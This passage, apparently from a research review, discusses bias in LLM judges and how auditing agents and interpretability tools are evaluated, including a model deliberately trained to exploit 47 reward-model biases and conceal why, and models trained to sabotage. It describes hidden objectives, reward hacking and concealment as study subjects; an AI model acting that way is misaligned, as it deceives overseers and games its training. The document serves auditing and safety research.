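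*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports this explanation. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had chosen from a shared list, so writing style could not reveal the source. The judges no longer preferred their own choices. The preference returned when the researchers labelled the choices as the judge's own or another's, whether or not the label was true. In the clinical study, by contrast, revealing the models' names slightly weakened the preference. Hiding names is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not remove the familiar style.

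Model judges differ in how much they favour their own answers or those of related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), after controls for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge that checked whether titles were in a catalogue was about equally accurate for a model from its own vendor and for three others. That task leaves less room for taste than ranking medical advice does, which may explain the difference.

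Most of this evidence is about answer quality, not misconduct. A judge that rates medical advice from its own model family higher might still detect deception equally well in all subject models. Until someone measures this, a safety comparison between families needs either error rates for each family or judges from several families.

### A subject with a hidden objective

Unlike a judge, an investigating agent chooses its own experiments, questions the subject model, examines the subject model's internals and writes a report. Researchers test such reports by having agents investigate subject models with planted secrets.

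*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced the subject model that most of this work has used. The model's objective is to do whatever it predicts will score highly with a reward model, the network that grades answers during training and whose scores may not match what users want. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

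In Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues first tested human investigators. Four teams received the subject model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered its objective. They used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The people who trained the subject graded the teams' reports, and the teams had different levels of access to the model and its data.

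Agents have found the task harder. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

### What a comparison of tools isolates

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to agents that could talk to the subject model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the subject model's training data. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original study.

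An agent won if its report established that the subject knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon; a list of odd habits was not enough. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, followed a rubric from earlier work, which the researchers extended to credit evidence from the subject's internals. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. They then froze the rubric and applied it to every run.

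Freezing the rubric prevented the researchers from adjusting it in response to later results. But agreement on the reports used for tuning doesn't measure the error rate on new ones. Even 22 correct grades in a row on new reports would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%. This matters because successes were rare. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with NLAs, four to five times that of the baselines.

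The low baseline suggests that the grader seldom credited failed reports from agents without an NLA. Its specificity could be lower for reports that quote NLA explanations, since the extended rubric allows credit for them. The grader's error rate would then depend on the tool, as a judge's can depend on the subject. The SAE results make this less likely, because the rubric also allowed credit for SAE evidence, and agents with SAEs did not reliably do better than agents without them.

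The comparison used the same subject, agent and grader throughout, so it isolates how much a tool helps this agent with this subject. NLAs helped most when the agent had no access to the training data. Typically the agent noticed a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found NLA explanations describing it as a known bias of reward models. The NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits agents discovered.

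A tool's apparent value also depends on how the agent uses it. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the Oxford paper, did better than agents that could search all of the training data. Agents with all of the data mostly searched the later stages of training, where they seemed to expect the cause to be. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA gave no benefit in that condition. Some of these results might reverse with an agent that searched more sensibly.

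The comparison also does not show why the NLA did better than the SAE. Both learned from general text without the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the subject, so its weights already contained the subject's knowledge of the paper. It may have drawn on this knowledge when it explained an activation. Applying the same NLA to activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show whether the NLA itself was supplying the idea of reward-model bias.

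The researchers also knew which layer to train both tools at, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general concept. Someone auditing a new model would not have this guidance about which layer to use.

Finally, every run involved a subject with a hidden objective, so the win rates don't measure false accusations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless subjects in a test of Anthropic's auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to openly sabotage the company and flagged neither harmless one. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged half of harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

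### Grading an agent against published research

When there is no planted secret, researchers can test whether an agent reproduces what human experts found. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* for six published analyses of circuits, the groups of components inside a model that carry out a particular task. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

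The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its account, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another call to Claude grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to those in the published papers. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step. The evaluation compared only final answers, so the agent's extra experiments did not count towards its score, even where they tested a hypothesis more thoroughly.

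Some of the agent's apparent errors were faults in the reference. The published analysis of Pythia-160M describes one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Another paper describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object in puzzles about the contents of boxes. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the 500 examples checked. An agent could therefore lose marks for describing the other 28 heads more accurately than the experts did.

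The agent can also succeed by recalling published results instead of investigating. When asked directly, Claude recited the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, including the positions and functions of individual heads. During the investigation it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. They also contained some errors, so neither their wording nor their accuracy would have revealed that Claude knew the paper. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit.

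Guessing is harder to rule out than memory. Claude did not recognise the research on boxes, but from a single example it outlined a mechanism much like the published one. So choosing an agent that has not read the relevant paper, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem. It would help to ask the agent for its best guess before it runs any experiments, and to give credit only for what it adds to that guess.

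To see whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − *α*) · true result + *α* · shuffled result

An agent working from memory should do equally well at every noise level *α*. On the circuit that Claude had memorised, accuracy changed little at moderate noise but fell substantially when *α* was above 0.7, so memory cannot explain all of the agent's success. The agent's stable scores at moderate noise could mean that it relied on memory there or that it recognised the true pattern through the noise.

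### Testing the groups without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the subject's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and compute

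distance = ½ (√JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV))

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the probabilities of the next token. They then check whether heads that the agent put in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For each head, the silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to its own group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

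Across five tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, with large differences between runs. Its best run on the acronym completion task scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts. On four of the five tasks, groups with higher scores tended to agree better with the published groups.

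An agent could raise this score by recalling a paper's groups, though not its wording, because the experts' groups score well. The measure also tests only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the right heads but described their function wrongly would score just as well. Swapping may also penalise heads that do the same job in different layers, since each has learned to work with the activations at its own layer. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. To test the descriptions as well, researchers could train new networks with planted circuits and keep the answers unpublished until the agent has finished.
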